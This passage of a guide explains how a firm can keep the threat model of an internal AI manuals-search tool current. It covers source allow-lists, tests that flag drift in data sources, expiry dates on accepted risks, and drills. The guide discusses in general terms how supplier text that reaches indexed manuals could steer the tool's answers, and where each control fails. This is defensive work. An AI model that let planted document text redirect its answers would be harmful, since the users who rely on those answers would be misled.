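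It would help to agree on the list before anyone wants to make a change. According to ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, a third-party copy of federal control requirements, FedRAMP has the provider describe in advance which types of change would affect the risk, and the authorising official approves those types. The example firm does the same by writing its trigger conditions before the purchasing department has a project to defend. It should also keep the first step of a review short, because people have less reason to avoid asking if the owner can settle a simple case in an hour.

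### Making the condition enforce itself

Software can enforce some conditions whether or not anyone remembers to read them.

**An allow-list of document sources.** Microsoft includes allow lists for retrieval among the protections that teams should design into an AI system. For the manuals tool, the check could work like this:

1. The indexer reads the location of each new file and the account that saved it.
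2. It compares both with a list of approved folders and accounts.
3. If either is missing from the list, it leaves the file out of the index.
4. It sends the owner the file's name and a link to the entry on supplier documents.
5. The owner can approve a source for outside text only after recording that the required control works.

This check might take a developer a day or two to build, well under the break-even example's limit of roughly 9.5 days. Because it fails closed, when the documentation team renames a folder, the indexer will refuse legitimate manuals until someone corrects the list. Staff may get answers from an old edition in the meantime.

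The check verifies who saved a file, not who wrote it. A manual with a pasted paragraph will pass, and so will a supplier's data sheet saved by a technical writer with an approved account. If buyers have approved accounts too, the check won't stop the case that worries the firm most. The firm should therefore approve only the few people who write manuals, and have everyone else submit documents through them.

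Many teams run automatic tests before accepting a code change. The firm could add a test that lists every data source the tool can read, every function it can call and every network from which people can reach it. If the list differs from the one in the threat model, the test fails, and the developer needs the owner's approval to continue. Trail of Bits similarly suggests writing custom rules to check that the code and settings enforce the controls in the design.

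The test takes little effort to run, but someone has to maintain it, and it will sometimes stop a harmless change. A developer in a hurry could also edit the approved list, so changes to that file should need the owner's approval as well. The test covers only the tool's code and settings, so it will miss a change IT makes to a firewall rule, or a colleague who starts copying the tool's answers into another system. The monthly attempt to reach the tool from outside would catch a firewall mistake, though possibly several weeks late.

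If an accepted risk has an expiry date, the firm stops accepting it on that date unless somebody renews the decision. The date achieves little if the only consequence is a reminder email. Shutting down the tool would get attention, but it would punish staff for a manager's oversight. A reasonable compromise is for the indexer to stop accepting new documents on the expiry date while the tool keeps answering questions from the old ones. The firm must then make sure that someone can renew the entry while the owner is away, because a safety update missing from the index could do more harm than the threat.

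An expiry date is a poor way to catch a particular change. If an unnoticed change is equally likely at any time of the year, an annual review will find it about six months late on average. Owners may also renew an entry without checking it. The firm can make that harder by requiring new evidence at each renewal, such as a current list of everyone who can write to the manuals folder.

### How entries fail, and how the failure shows

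An entry may have no real owner because it names "the project team" or a manager who has since left the firm. The signs are alerts that nobody answers and expiry dates that pass without a decision. A quick test is to ask the named person what the entry requires. If they have never heard of it, the entry has no owner in practice. The owner also needs the authority to delay a project, because without it they can only record the objection.

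Some conditions for reassessing a threat cannot be observed. With a condition such as "Reassess if attackers become interested in us", the firm would probably first learn of that interest from an attack. Such entries seem to need no attention because their conditions never appear to be met. The owner can test an entry by trying to show that its condition has not been met today. The owner has nothing to show that attackers are uninterested, but can check the public-access condition against the login settings, the list of programs that query the tool and the result of the last test from outside.

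Several small changes can also add up to a large one without meeting any condition. Suppose this happens over ten months:

1. The firm gives staff accounts to some contract engineers.
2. The engineers write service notes, which the documentation team adds to the manuals.
3. To save time, they paste suppliers' bulletins into the notes.
4. A developer adds a button that copies an answer into a draft email, which the employee then sends.

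A supplier's text can now influence an answer that an employee sends out of the firm with one click, even though people with staff accounts wrote every document, nobody without an account can ask a question, and the tool itself sends nothing. Each step looks harmless compared with the previous one. The problem shows only when someone compares the tool with the original assumption, so the owner should do that at each renewal. Tufts University advises checking that the threat model matches what the team built, starting with the diagram. For the manuals tool, the most useful check would be to trace again who writes the text, since three of the four steps changed that.

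The people whose actions could break the assumption may never see the record. Ray's developers published their assumption, but many users still exposed their clusters. Microsoft warns that users may assume an AI system has safeguards it lacks. When developers cannot resolve a threat, ETSI requires them to tell the organisation running the system, which must then tell its users. Trail of Bits likewise sees an up-to-date threat model as a way to document truthfully what protection users can expect.

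The example firm can find out whether it has this problem by asking a few buyers what they are allowed to put in the manuals folder. If they don't know, a notice where they save the files would be better than sending them the whole threat model, which is unlikely to help. The notice could read "Staff-written documents only. Ask the documentation team before adding anything else."

### Whether anyone goes back to the record

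None of this guidance includes evidence that teams revisit the assumptions they record. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, advises that threat models must be regularly reviewed to remain effective, but does not report whether organisations do this. HITRUST has assessors sample an organisation's records to confirm that it did the threat modelling. It also suggests measuring the percentage of new threats and incidents for which the organisation did no threat modelling, but gives no results. That measure would not cover changes in data sources and users.

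The firm can get some evidence of its own by running drills. Someone outside the documentation team could try to add a harmless file from an unapproved source, and the firm could see whether the indexer refuses it and the owner responds. If all ten drills succeeded, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Even that rate would justify waiting under the main figures in the break-even example, if half of unnoticed changes led to the loss. The drills would have to use the routes people really take, including a technical writer saving a file as a favour to a buyer.
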